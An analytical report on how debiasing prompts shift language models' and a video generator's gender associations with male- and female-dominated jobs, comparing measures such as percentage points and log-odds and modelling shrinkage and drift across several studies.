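Small changes in an instruction's wording can affect answers more than whether a job is male-dominated or female-dominated. On explicit questions about male-dominated jobs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 91.5% male answers under instruction 4 and 16.4% under instruction 6. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave 97.1% under instruction 4, which was higher than without any instruction, and 6.9% under instruction 5. A study that tested only one instruction would have reported that prompting fails on these questions if it chose instruction 4, but that it works very well if it chose 5 or 6.

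The small set of question templates adds more uncertainty. In the fourth version's instruction tests, each percentage for a group of jobs averages 100 prompts, made by combining five templates with twenty jobs. These prompts are not independent tests, since an unusual template affects all twenty jobs at once. The results tables also give no margins of error. Increases and decreases of a few points in a single model may therefore be noise, and counts such as 24 of 60 include some very small changes. The 57 increases against 12 on implicit questions are harder to dismiss, but the 60 combinations involve related models and share the same templates, so a different set of five templates could change many of the results together.

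Chen and colleagues acknowledge that model performance can vary strongly with the prompt and that they can't make definitive claims about other settings. They leave open whether some stereotypes are harder to reduce than others.

The models are also old, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. GPT-3 was already an early system when the first version appeared, and the open models date from 2023 and 2024. However, a similar imbalance has appeared in a newer kind of system, the video generator Sora. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) found that debiasing prompts moved videos of male-associated jobs closer to neutral, while videos of nurses and elementary school teachers became more strongly associated with women.

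## Does the answer depend on how change is measured?

The choice of measure can determine which group of jobs appears to change less after an instruction. In one OccuGender test, male-dominated jobs changed less than female-dominated jobs in percentage points but more in log-odds, based on the same answers. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a critique of how researchers evaluate gender bias, argues that the large number of metrics makes it difficult or even impossible to compare debiasing methods.

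The OccuGender study, which first appeared as *Understanding Stereotypes in Language Models* (Mattern, Jin and colleagues, 2022), reports only shares of answers. The log-odds and fitted numbers below were calculated for this report from the study's published averages.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is how many percentage points male answers fall for male-dominated jobs, or female answers for female-dominated jobs. Another is the gap that remains after the instruction, which shows how lopsided the answers still are but not how much the instruction changed them.

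Both of these measures count neutral answers in the total, while the share among gendered answers leaves them out. If $M$ and $F$ are the male and female shares of all answers, the male share among gendered answers is $M/(M+F)$.

The fourth measure is the change in log-odds,

$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{F_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{after}}} - \ln\frac{F_{\text{before}}}{M_{\text{before}}}$$

Log-odds are zero when male and female answers are equally common, positive when female answers are more common, and negative when male answers are. Each doubling of the ratio of female to male answers adds 0.69, whatever the starting ratio. This scale suits language models because a model calculates a score for every possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores.

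Gemma-2-9B, a base model, shows how much the measures can differ. On explicit questions about male-dominated jobs, it gave 98.8% male and 1.1% female answers without an instruction, and 95.6% male and 4.3% female answers under instruction 1, which asks for a world without gender bias. The female share rose by 3.2 percentage points. The ratio of male to female answers fell from about 90 to 1 to about 22 to 1, which raised the log-odds of a female answer by 1.40 (from −4.50 to −3.10).

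For female-dominated jobs, the same instruction cut female answers from 89.2% to 57.2%. The log-odds fell from 2.12 to 0.29, a shift of 1.83 in the opposite direction. Female-dominated jobs therefore changed ten times as much as male-dominated jobs in percentage points, but only 1.3 times as much in log-odds.

The order reverses under instruction 3, which asks the model to assume that all genders are equally common in every occupation. The table gives both cases for Gemma-2-9B on explicit questions. "Majority" means male answers for male-dominated jobs and female answers for female-dominated jobs.

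| Measure | Instruction 1: male-dominated | Instruction 1: female-dominated | Instruction 3: male-dominated | Instruction 3: female-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in majority answers | 3.2 points | 32.0 points | 8.9 points | 19.4 points |
| Remaining gap | 91 points | 14 points | 80 points | 40 points |
| Majority share of gendered answers | 96% | 57% | 90% | 70% |
| Shift in log-odds towards even | 1.40 | 1.83 | 2.27 | 1.27 |

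Under instruction 3, female-dominated jobs changed about twice as much in percentage points, and male-dominated jobs changed nearly twice as much in log-odds.

### Why the measures disagree

The same shift in log-odds changes a percentage much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Halving the ratio of male to female answers always shifts the log-odds by 0.69, but the male share falls by about 1 point when the ratio goes from 90:1 to 45:1 and by nearly 17 points when it goes from 2:1 to 1:1. Gemma-2-9B's answers about male-dominated jobs started very close to 100% male, where even a large shift in log-odds changes few answers.

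Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) illustrate it in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* with simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring cut quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among workers on site. The reduction was about four times as large on site when measured in percentage points, but about two and a half times as large among remote workers when measured in log-odds.

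Both calculations are correct, and Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points, as should someone who wants to know how many plumbers in a model's stories will be women. Log-odds are more useful for measuring how far an instruction shifted the model's odds of writing "he" rather than "she", including in jobs where the change is too small to affect many answers.

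A difference between two groups of jobs on one scale is therefore weak evidence of anything special about either group. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that if a treatment and a group characteristic both affect an outcome, the treatment's effect must differ between groups when measured as a difference, as a ratio, or both. Jobs and instructions both affect a model's answers, so one group will almost always look more resistant on some measure.

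A rise and a fall remain different on any scale that keeps values in the same order, but some other differences disappear when the scale changes. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls a difference between two effects removable if stretching or compressing the scale, without reordering its values, can make the effects equal. Its example is a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal changes in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14.

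The one-way result in GPT-3 is of this more robust kind. On implicit questions under instruction 4, answers against the stereotype became far more common for male-dominated jobs but slightly rarer for female-dominated jobs. The fall is small enough to be noise, but even if female-dominated jobs showed no change, they would still differ from male-dominated jobs on any scale. In both Gemma-2-9B cases, answers against the stereotype became more common for both groups, so only the sizes of the effects differ, and a different scale could remove that difference.

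### Neutral answers

Leaving out neutral answers can change the direction of a result. On implicit questions about female-dominated jobs, instruction 6 led the ten open models to answer "they" more often, which lowered the average share of female answers much more than that of male answers. Men's share therefore fell slightly among all answers but rose from about 22% to about 28% among gendered answers.

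The rise was still much smaller than that for women in male-dominated jobs, whose share of gendered answers rose from about 11% to about 37%. So the imbalance remains on this measure, but the two changes differ in size instead of direction.

An increase in neutral answers can also shrink the gap without changing the ratio of female to male answers. On explicit questions about female-dominated jobs, instruction 6 cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gap from 76.0 to 27.3 points, but the ratio of female to male answers stayed near 10 to 1. Neutral answers rose from less than a tenth of the total to about two-thirds, reducing female and male answers by nearly the same proportion. The instruction therefore lowered the measured bias by almost two-thirds when measured by the gap, but hardly at all when measured by log-odds.

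In the implicit tests by Mattern and colleagues, instruction 6 reduced GPT-3's gap for female-dominated jobs from 83.2 to 28.9 points, but the ratio of female to male answers rose from 14:1 to more than 50:1. The second ratio is imprecise because only 0.5% of the answers were male. Log-odds become unreliable when nearly all answers are neutral, because rounding a tiny share can change them substantially.

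Some of the shift to neutral answers may come from the mention of gender rather than from the request to avoid stereotypes. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and whether they contained instructions typical of a test. Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, although none asked the model to be fair. A debiasing instruction also mentions gender, so it could reduce male answers in the same way.

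Gao and Kreiss also found that counting the pronouns a model chooses often exaggerates effects compared with measuring the pronouns' probabilities. One likely reason is that counting choices can turn a slight preference into a complete one. If a model gives "he" a probability of 55% and "she" 45%, and always picks the more likely word, it will write "he" every time. If an instruction reverses these probabilities, the count shifts by 100 percentage points, while the probabilities change by only 10. Studies that use the same formula can therefore also disagree because some count choices and others measure probabilities.

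### Shrinkage and drift

An instruction can affect answers in two ways at once. It can pull both groups of jobs towards an even split, which is shrinkage, and it can move all jobs towards the same gender, which is drift. In log-odds, the two fit into one line:

$$L_{\text{new}} = d + k\,L_{\text{old}}$$

Here $L$ is the log-odds of female to male answers, $d$ is the drift, with positive values towards women, and $k$ is the shrinkage factor. There is no shrinkage if $k$ is 1, while a $k$ of 0.5 means the instruction halves every job's distance from an even split before adding the drift.

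Some evidence supports treating drift as an addition to log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) modelled how a language model's preference between two concepts changes as researchers add examples to the prompt and adjust the model's internal activity. The paper's formula adds the two influences in log-odds, and the points where it predicted the preference would flip correlated at 0.97 with the observed points. The experiments used examples rather than debiasing instructions, so they make the formula plausible here but do not confirm it.

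With one average for male-dominated jobs ($m$) and one for female-dominated jobs ($f$), there are two equations and two unknowns:

$$k = \frac{L_{f,\text{new}} - L_{m,\text{new}}}{L_{f,\text{old}} - L_{m,\text{old}}}, \qquad d = L_{f,\text{new}} - k\,L_{f,\text{old}}$$

For Gemma-2-9B under instruction 1, the distance between the groups fell from 2.12 + 4.50 = 6.62 to 0.29 + 3.10 = 3.39. The shrinkage factor is therefore about 0.51, and the drift is about −0.80, towards men. For the base model Mistral-7B on implicit questions under instruction 6, the factor is about 0.41 and the drift is about +0.90, towards women.

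The table shows how the drift affects two hypothetical jobs that start equally far from an even split. One starts with nine male answers for every female answer, and the other starts with the reverse ratio. The table applies the two fitted lines to both jobs and ignores neutral answers.

| | Job that starts 90% male | Job that starts 90% female |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, implicit, instruction 6 | 50% male | 86% female |
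| Gemma-2-9B, explicit, instruction 1 | 87% male | 58% female |

The female-dominated job seems more resistant to change with Mistral-7B's numbers, and the male-dominated job does with Gemma-2-9B's. In each case, the formula applies the same shrinkage and drift to both jobs. Shrinkage moves them towards the middle by the same amount, and drift then moves one closer to the middle and the other away from it.

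Real groups rarely start equally far from the middle, so it helps to ask what proportion of its original distance each group covers. If male-dominated jobs start at $-a$ and female-dominated jobs at $b$, the proportions are

$$(1-k) + \frac{d}{a} \quad \text{and} \quad (1-k) - \frac{d}{b}$$

respectively. Without drift they are equal. A drift towards women raises the proportion for male-dominated jobs and lowers it for female-dominated jobs, while a drift towards men does the reverse. On this measure, the sign of the drift alone decides which group seems to resist. In the Gemma-2-9B case, male-dominated jobs covered 31% of their distance from an even split and female-dominated jobs covered 86%. With the same shrinkage and no drift, both would have covered 49%.

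This also explains the reversal under instruction 3, where the fitted factor is about 0.47 and the drift is only −0.14. Male-dominated jobs moved further in log-odds mainly because they started more than twice as far from the middle. They covered a smaller proportion of that distance, 50% against 60% for female-dominated jobs.

If the drift is strong enough, answers for one group become more stereotyped. GPT-3's implicit answers under instruction 4 fit a shrinkage factor of 0.56 and a drift of +1.37 towards women. For female-dominated jobs, shrinkage alone would have lowered the log-odds by 1.18, but the drift was larger, so the model associated these jobs slightly more with women than before.

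Psychologists use the same kind of formula to describe how people misjudge probabilities. The version in *Dissecting Bayes*, a study of how people estimate probabilities from small samples, includes a fixed point, which is a probability that the distortion leaves unchanged. For an instruction, the fixed point in log-odds is $d/(1-k)$, which corresponds to about 82% women for Mistral-7B and about 84% men for Gemma-2-9B. Neither instruction pulled the model towards an even split, although instruction 6 asked for equal probabilities.

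These fits describe the results but can't test the formula, because two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two averages. The equations would have produced a factor and a drift even if Gemma-2-9B had applied one rule to plumbers and roofers and an unrelated rule to nurses and secretaries. The two main examples also differ in model, question type and instruction, so they don't show which of these differences changes the sign.

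Averaging adds a further distortion, because the log-odds of an average share differ from the average of the log-odds. Suppose that half of a group's jobs get 50% female answers and the other half get 0.1%, with no neutral answers, and that an instruction adds 1 to the log-odds of every job. The shares become 73.1% and 0.27%, so the group average rises from about 25% to about 37%. The log-odds of that average rise by only 0.55. A group with a few extreme jobs can therefore seem less affected by an instruction that shifted the log-odds of all its jobs equally.

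### What a proper test needs

The most important missing data are results for individual jobs. For each job and template, a researcher would record the male, female and neutral probabilities with and without the instruction, then fit

$$L_{j,\text{new}} = d + k\,L_{j,\text{old}} + g\,m_j + e_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if job $j$ is male-dominated and 0 otherwise, and $e_j$ is the part that the line doesn't explain. The number $g$ is the direct test of resistance. If it is near zero, male-dominated jobs change about as much as their starting point predicts. If it is clearly negative, they stay more male than drift and shrinkage can explain.

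The test should include jobs that men and women hold in similar numbers. OccuGender's forty jobs are all strongly male-dominated or female-dominated, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of being male-dominated from the effect of starting far from an even split. Jobs that a model links equally with men and women would also show drift almost directly, because shrinkage leaves log-odds of zero unchanged.

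A study of a different kind of gender bias shows why such a comparison is useful. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) measured how mentioning something stereotypically male or female, such as a hardware store or a cosmetics store, changed a model's guess about a person's gender. It compared each prompt's log-odds with those of a control prompt and included 21 gender-neutral concepts alongside 124 gendered ones. Even the neutral concepts moved the log-odds slightly towards women. This shift cancels out when male and female concepts are averaged together, but it can distort a comparison between them, just as drift can.

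Two control sentences would help in testing debiasing instructions. An irrelevant sentence of similar length would show the effect of adding any text, and a sentence that mentions gender without asking for fairness would isolate the effect that Gao and Kreiss found. Researchers should also report the neutral share separately and state how much of the model's total probability goes to the words counted. Chen, West and Gonen calculated log-odds only for base models because instruction-tuned models gave the gendered words negligible probability at the point measured.

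Noise in the starting values can also look like shrinkage. A job that looks unusually male only because of one odd template will probably look less extreme in the next measurement, even if the instruction does nothing, and this flattens the fitted line. Measuring each job's starting point twice, with separate sets of templates, would show how much of the apparent shrinkage is noise.

The margins of error should reflect variation among both jobs and templates. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) fits a model with a separate baseline for each moral scenario and estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios. A test of debiasing instructions could likewise resample whole jobs and whole templates, though five templates are probably too few to estimate how much the wording matters.

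A statistical model can also produce false differences between groups if its assumptions don't suit the scale of the outcome (Domingue et al., 2022). A linear model of percentages would be risky here because many of the male-dominated jobs start close to 100%.

Even a test with results for individual items can depend on a few of them. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested whether models assigned stereotypically male phrases to women more often than they assigned stereotypically female phrases to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did (p = 0.034), but leaving out three control phrases raised the p-value to 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Mistral Small 4 showed the same difference, which remained significant without those phrases.

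## Does the imbalance appear in other tasks and newer systems?

Outside language models, the video generator Sora shows the closest parallel to GPT-3's one-way result. In a study of invented people, a debiasing instruction also moved language models away from men, even where men were already rare. Evidence from other tasks is harder to interpret because most studies of debiasing instructions report one overall score instead of separate results for each direction.

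### Videos and invented people

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* used 30 five-second Sora videos for each job, each showing a worker's face on a grey background. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt and made new videos: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Another version of the sentence used "response" instead of "output". Neither version mentions gender.

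The test included five male-dominated jobs (engineer, doctor, airline pilot, software developer and security guard) and five female-dominated ones (nurse, housekeeper, secretary, librarian and elementary school teacher). The researchers used an image model to turn each video into a list of numbers, then compared these with the numbers for videos of men and of women. They reported the difference in standard deviations, as Cohen's d. A positive d means a job's videos are closer to those of men, and the researchers treated values between −0.2 and 0.2 as neutral.

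With the extra sentence, the male-dominated jobs moved into the neutral range, while nurses and elementary school teachers became more female. The other three female-dominated jobs also stayed outside the neutral range, but it is less clear which way they shifted. The paper's discussion says that every job shifted towards women, but its summary of the job results lists only nurses and teachers as becoming more female.

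Two other results suggest that the extra sentence shifted the videos towards particular groups. Videos of Nobel Peace Prize winners were already slightly closer to women, with a d of −0.10, and the two versions of the sentence moved them to −0.23 and −0.26. Videos of janitors, postal workers and security guards started closer to white people and ended closer to Black people. If the sentence had only weakened existing associations, all of these values would have moved closer to zero without crossing it.

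However, a neutral score is weak evidence of an even split. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 original videos for doctors, engineers and software developers, yet doctors scored −0.04, almost exactly neutral. The researchers attribute this to details such as work clothes, which can hide a link with gender. When they compared the doctor videos with videos of male and female doctors instead of men and women in general, d rose above 0.8. The direction of the shifts is therefore more reliable than the claim that male-dominated jobs became balanced.

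Language models show a similar shift when they invent people. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) had five models fill in a short description of a Palestinian or an Israeli, including the person's job and, in some prompts, gender. They then repeated the task with a warning to avoid harmful assumptions and stereotypes.

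The warning cut the share of men in GPT-4.1's descriptions from 76% to 45%, closer to an even split. But the share also fell in models that already described men less than half the time. Without the warning, men made up about 38% of the people in Llama 3.3 70B's descriptions and about 10% in Qwen3 32B's. With it, both models replaced most of these men with women or non-binary people. If the warning only moved models towards balance, Qwen3 would have described more men.

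Aizaz and Nguyen don't break these figures down by job, so they can't show whether the men disappeared from male-dominated or female-dominated work. The setting is also unusual, because some of the prompts mentioned the war in Gaza and the warning covered stereotypes of every kind. Still, men became even rarer where they were already a minority, which is hard to explain without drift.

### Career advice

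Career advice reverses the task, because the prompt gives the person's gender and the model picks the job. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested Llama 3.3 70B with four short biographies of recent graduates. Each biography described two experiences of leadership or independent achievement and two of helping or cooperating with others. The researchers tested each biography with 100 male and 100 female names, changing only the name and pronouns.

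The study tested two system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. One included the sentence "Do not be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs based on someone's gender" and told the model to rely only on the person's experiences, skills and interests. The other told the model to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women, and to deny any bias if asked. The study counted a job as male-dominated or female-dominated if one gender held more than 60% of positions in US labour statistics. The jobs on the OccuGender list are well above that threshold.

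The table shows the jobs the model recommended, with 400 essays in each row.

| System prompt | Person | Male-dominated job | Female-dominated job | Mixed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against stereotypes | Man | 67.5% | 0.8% | 31.8% |
| Against stereotypes | Woman | 67.5% | 2.8% | 29.8% |
| For stereotypes | Man | 54.5% | 0.0% | 45.5% |
| For stereotypes | Woman | 0.0% | 93.5% | 6.5% |

With the prompt against stereotypes, a person's gender made almost no difference to the advice, as intended. But the model recommended a female-dominated job in only 14 of 800 essays, although half of the experiences in every biography involved helping or working with others.

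The change between the two prompts was very one-sided. Women's share of male-dominated jobs rose from zero to 67.5%, while men's share of female-dominated jobs rose from zero to 0.8%. Neither group had more room to change. Men were also more likely to get a male-dominated job under the prompt against stereotypes than under the prompt that required such jobs for them.

That comparison is between two opposite instructions. Hossain and colleagues never ran the model without a system prompt, so the study doesn't show how much the debiasing instruction changed its recommendations. The model may have recommended male-dominated jobs to everyone by default. The biographies may also have encouraged this, since one graduate had won a programming contest and another had built a circuit. With only four biographies, those two achievements could account for much of the 67.5%.

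The study includes people who worked without AI, but they are a poor substitute for the missing test. In a second experiment, 123 students each wrote a career plan for one of the graduates, either alone or with help from the model under one of the two prompts. Students working alone suggested a job that matched the graduate's gender stereotype in 18 of 40 plans. Those whose assistant had the prompt against stereotypes did so in 16 of 41, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.66). With that prompt, students suggested male-dominated jobs for 13 of 21 men and 12 of 20 women, close to the model's own rates.

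The study's summary measure would hide a one-way change. It is the share of essays in which the job matches the stereotype for the person's gender. If men and women receive the same advice, and there are equally many essays about each, the measure is

$$S = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of male-dominated jobs and $b$ the share of female-dominated jobs. Sending everyone into engineering gives 50%, and so does sending everyone into nursing. Under the prompt against stereotypes the model scored 35.1%, down from 74.0% under the opposite prompt. The fall is real, but nothing in the lower number reveals that hardly anyone, man or woman, was still getting a female-dominated job.

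### Choosing between two jobs

*Bias after Prompting* tested four open models on sentences from WinoBias, a benchmark with 40 occupations and 3,160 sentences. Each sentence contains two jobs and one pronoun, like the doctor and nurse sentence in Kotek's experiment. In half of the sentences, the grammar determines who the pronoun refers to. In the other half, the pronoun could refer to either worker.

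Each job's score is how often the model picks the job when the pronoun is "he" minus how often it picks it when the pronoun is "she". The researchers average the absolute values of these scores over all jobs. An average of zero means the pronoun makes no difference.

The researchers list eleven debiasing prompts, including "You are an assistant that avoids gender stereotypes and answers truthfully", and report results only for those that worked best, which still had little effect. The table shows the average bias when the prompt also contained three worked examples.

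| Model | Without debiasing prompt | With debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.2% | 31.9% |

The paper also reports tests without worked examples, but in those tests the starting figures for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are identical in every column. This is probably a copying error, so the tests with examples are a safer basis for comparison.

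Stereotypes about individual jobs also persisted. The researchers compared each job's score under various prompts with its score when the model simply continued the text. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.96 or higher under debiasing prompts of this kind. The ranking of jobs therefore hardly changed, although the bias could still have weakened if the scores shrank overall.

Stating the opposite of the stereotype worked much better than asking for fairness. For each sentence, the researchers told the model that all or most workers in the stereotypically female job were men and all or most in the stereotypically male job were women. In Llama 3 8B, the "all" version cut the average bias to 18.1% and the "most" version to 9.3%. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" left it at about 29%, so the improvement didn't come merely from adding a sentence. The correlation also became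 negative, which means the model tended to reverse the usual links. Falcon 40B changed less, and its correlation stayed at 0.87 under the "all" version.

None of these results can be split by direction, partly because they drop the signs of the scores. Keeping the signs would barely help, because a model that picks one job in a sentence can't pick the other. Suppose a model can answer only "mechanic" or "nurse", and always picks the mechanic for "he" and the nurse for "she". The mechanic scores +100 and the nurse −100. If an instruction then makes the model pick the mechanic in half of the "she" sentences and changes nothing for "he", the scores become +50 and −50. Both scores move equally, although the model's answers changed only for "she". The real test also allowed the answer "Unknown", so its scores needn't mirror each other exactly, but the problem remains.

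Testing the direction of the imbalance would require separate rates for how often the model links "she" with the male-dominated job and "he" with the female-dominated one. The paper's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of both for Llama 3 8B with three worked examples and no debiasing prompt. On sentences where the grammar settles the answer, the model was right 97.9% of the time for "he", 95.9% for "she", and 99.6% when the correct answer fitted the stereotype. If all four combinations of pronoun and job type were equally common, the model was right about 96% of the time when "he" referred to the worker in the female-dominated job and about 92% when "she" referred to the worker in the male-dominated job.

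In this task, women in male-dominated jobs were the harder case, the reverse of GPT-3's result on implicit questions. The gap is only about four points and doesn't measure the effect of an instruction, but it suggests that men in female-dominated jobs may not be the harder case in every task.

### Hiring

In hiring, the models already leaned towards women without any instruction, and adding one didn't clearly change this. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format. Each CV appeared under twelve male and twelve female first names, always with the surname Sato, and the models scored each candidate from 1 to 10. Thirty CVs were for finance roles (finance manager and secretary) and thirty were for healthcare roles (doctor and nurse).

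On average, a CV scored 0.162 points higher with a woman's name. The advantage was small but appeared in all four roles. The effect size, which is the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences, was 0.207 for finance managers, 0.220 for doctors, 0.171 for nurses and 0.264 for secretaries. Its average was almost the same for the two male-dominated roles as for the two female-dominated ones.

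A uniform preference for women can look like progress or stereotyping, depending on the job. Favoring a woman over a man goes against the stereotype when the job is finance manager but fits it when the job is secretary.

The instruction told the models, in Japanese, to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and judge only the work history. The average advantage for women fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points. In the main statistical model, the instruction reduced it by 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The result is compatible with no effect or with a cut of around 40%. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and another might work better.

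The effect size fell from 0.383 to 0.287 in GPT-4o and from 0.310 to 0.242 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose from 0.072 (not statistically significant) to 0.125 (significant) in Llama 3.3 70B. The confidence intervals for the two Llama figures overlap a good deal, so the rise may be noise.

Overall, the female advantage shrank slightly, if it changed at all, which suggests that not every debiasing instruction pushes models towards women. The wording may be one reason, because an order to ignore gender is less likely to make a model favour women than a reminder about stereotypes. The task may be another, because each candidate's name already indicates their gender, so the model doesn't have to guess it.

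The study can't show whether the instruction affected male-dominated and female-dominated roles differently, because it reports results by role only for the test without the instruction.

### Frontier and reasoning models

No published test seems to have given the frontier models of 2026 a debiasing instruction and reported the effects on male-dominated and female-dominated occupations separately. The hiring study comes closest because it includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, but it doesn't break down the results by role. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* covers newer systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It asked the models for a name, an age and a gender to go with each phrase, but didn't tell them to avoid stereotypes. Gadhia and colleagues also gave no such instruction when they collected stories from Olmo 3.

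Results from older models may not hold for newer ones. Even within the GPT-5 family, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini spread men and women across occupations far less evenly than GPT-5 nano.

There is also little evidence on reasoning. In *Bias after Prompting*, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 34.4% when it reasoned step by step before answering, compared with 25.7% when it answered directly after three worked examples. The paper's text describes step-by-step reasoning as the fairer method, which contradicts these numbers. A small model prompted to reason is also very different from a model trained to reason. In Aizaz and Nguyen's study, the models' explanations consistently mentioned fairness after the warning, but the changes in the invented people varied from model to model, so an explanation that mentions fairness does not guarantee balanced results.

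### Which direction moved

The table compares these studies with the OccuGender results on implicit questions. For career advice, it shows the change between the prompt in favor of stereotypes and the prompt against them. For the other studies, it shows the change when a debiasing instruction is added.

| Study | Task | Women in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
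| OccuGender, ten open models | Choosing a pronoun | Rose in 57 of 60 cases | Rose in 12 of 60 cases |
| *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* | Making videos of workers | Association with women rose | Association with men fell for nurses and teachers; unclear for three other jobs |
| Aizaz and Nguyen | Inventing people | Not reported by job; fewer men overall | Not reported by job; fewer men overall |
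| Hossain and colleagues | Recommending careers | Rose from 0% to 67.5% | Rose from 0% to 0.8% |
| *Bias after Prompting* | Matching a pronoun to one of two jobs | Not reported; little change in overall bias | Not reported; little change in overall bias |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Scoring job candidates | Not reported by role; no significant change overall | Not reported by role; no significant change overall |

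## Why do instructions bring women into men's jobs more readily than men into women's jobs?

The imbalance probably has more than one cause, and no published experiment has isolated any of them. Post-training seems to make some models much more likely to choose women when an instruction mentions bias. Writing about fairness covers women in male-dominated jobs more than men in female-dominated ones, which may also contribute. The wording of the instructions explains less, because GPT-3 showed the same imbalance under instructions that named neither women nor men.

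On implicit questions, debiasing instructions usually shift answers towards women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, on top of any shift towards an even split. An explanation has to show why the instruction causes this extra shift, which a model's general preference for women doesn't do by itself. A full explanation would also cover explicit questions, where the extra shift is sometimes towards men.

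### Does post-training favour women?

The most detailed evidence comes from the October 2026 study of Olmo 3 by Gadhia and colleagues. Olmo 3's developer publishes its training data and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage of training, so outsiders can see when the model's behaviour changes. Gadhia and colleagues tested the seven-billion-weight version as a base model and after each of its three post-training stages.

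The researchers began with 284 job titles and removed entries that weren't ordinary jobs, such as retiree and mobster. They then kept the 84 titles that appeared at least 500 times in the finetuning data and chose 15 of them, from carpenter and mechanic to nurse and secretary. Each prompt gave a job, said whether the person had attended university, and left the model to fill in details such as name and gender. They generated 20 stories for every combination of prompt, checkpoint and randomness setting, for a total of 9,600.

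The table compares the odds of a female main character with those in the base model, after adjusting for occupation, education and randomness. It excludes stories in which the classifier found no gender.

| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference tuning | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
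| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Multiplying the odds of a female main character by 3.14 would raise women's share of the stories about a job from 10% in the base model to 26%, or from 90% to 97%. The statistical model applies the same multiplier to every job, so these figures don't show whether post-training affected male-dominated and female-dominated jobs differently. The job affected the odds far more than the stage of training did. The odds of a female main character were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist, and 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist.

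About 73% of the total increase in log-odds had appeared by the end of supervised finetuning, but some of that increase may be due to the base model receiving a different prompt. The later checkpoints all received the same prompts, and between them the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

The finetuning data does not obviously explain the increase. It contains about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, with 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones. This 7.7% surplus of female words is far too small to explain odds that more than doubled. Most mentions of occupations in the data were also male, so a model that copied them would have shown a decrease instead.

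The classifier that labelled workers' gender processed only the users' side of each example, though, whereas finetuning usually trains a model to produce the responses. If the responses contained many female engineers and doctors, the classifier would have missed them. Gadhia and colleagues also didn't analyse the preference data used in the next stage.

At least part of the preference for women was present before post-training. The base model made workers female more often than the US workforce would suggest in nearly all 84 candidate jobs. Choosing the 15 jobs partly from an early test of the base model could have exaggerated the pattern, but the result across all 84 makes that less of a concern.

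When the prompt stated the person's gender, post-training made the content of stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised finetuning and not statistically significant after the later stages. So post-training can affect stories about men and women unequally even when the model doesn't have to guess the gender, but these results can't explain why it guesses women more often.

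### From a preference to a response

None of the Olmo prompts asked the model to avoid stereotypes. A general preference for women would change each job's starting share of women, but that alone wouldn't make instructions work in only one direction. After post-training, the two jobs above had 26% and 97% women. An instruction that halved both log-odds would move them to 37% and 84%. The share of men in the female-dominated job would rise by about 13 percentage points, from 3% to 16%, while the share of women in the male-dominated job would rise by about 11.

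Post-training can therefore explain the imbalance only if it changes how a model responds to the instruction. Instruction-tuned models should then drift more towards women than their base models do. The OccuGender results of Mattern and colleagues allow a rough check. The table shows the drift on implicit questions for three model families, calculated from the published averages, with positive numbers indicating drift towards women. Instruction 1 asks for a world without gender bias, and instruction 4 points out that many people work in jobs linked with another gender.

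| Model family | Instruction 1: base | Instruction 1: instruction-tuned | Instruction 4: base | Instruction 4: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-7B | +0.47 | +2.09 | +0.48 | +2.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.18 | +1.31 | +0.29 | +1.07 |

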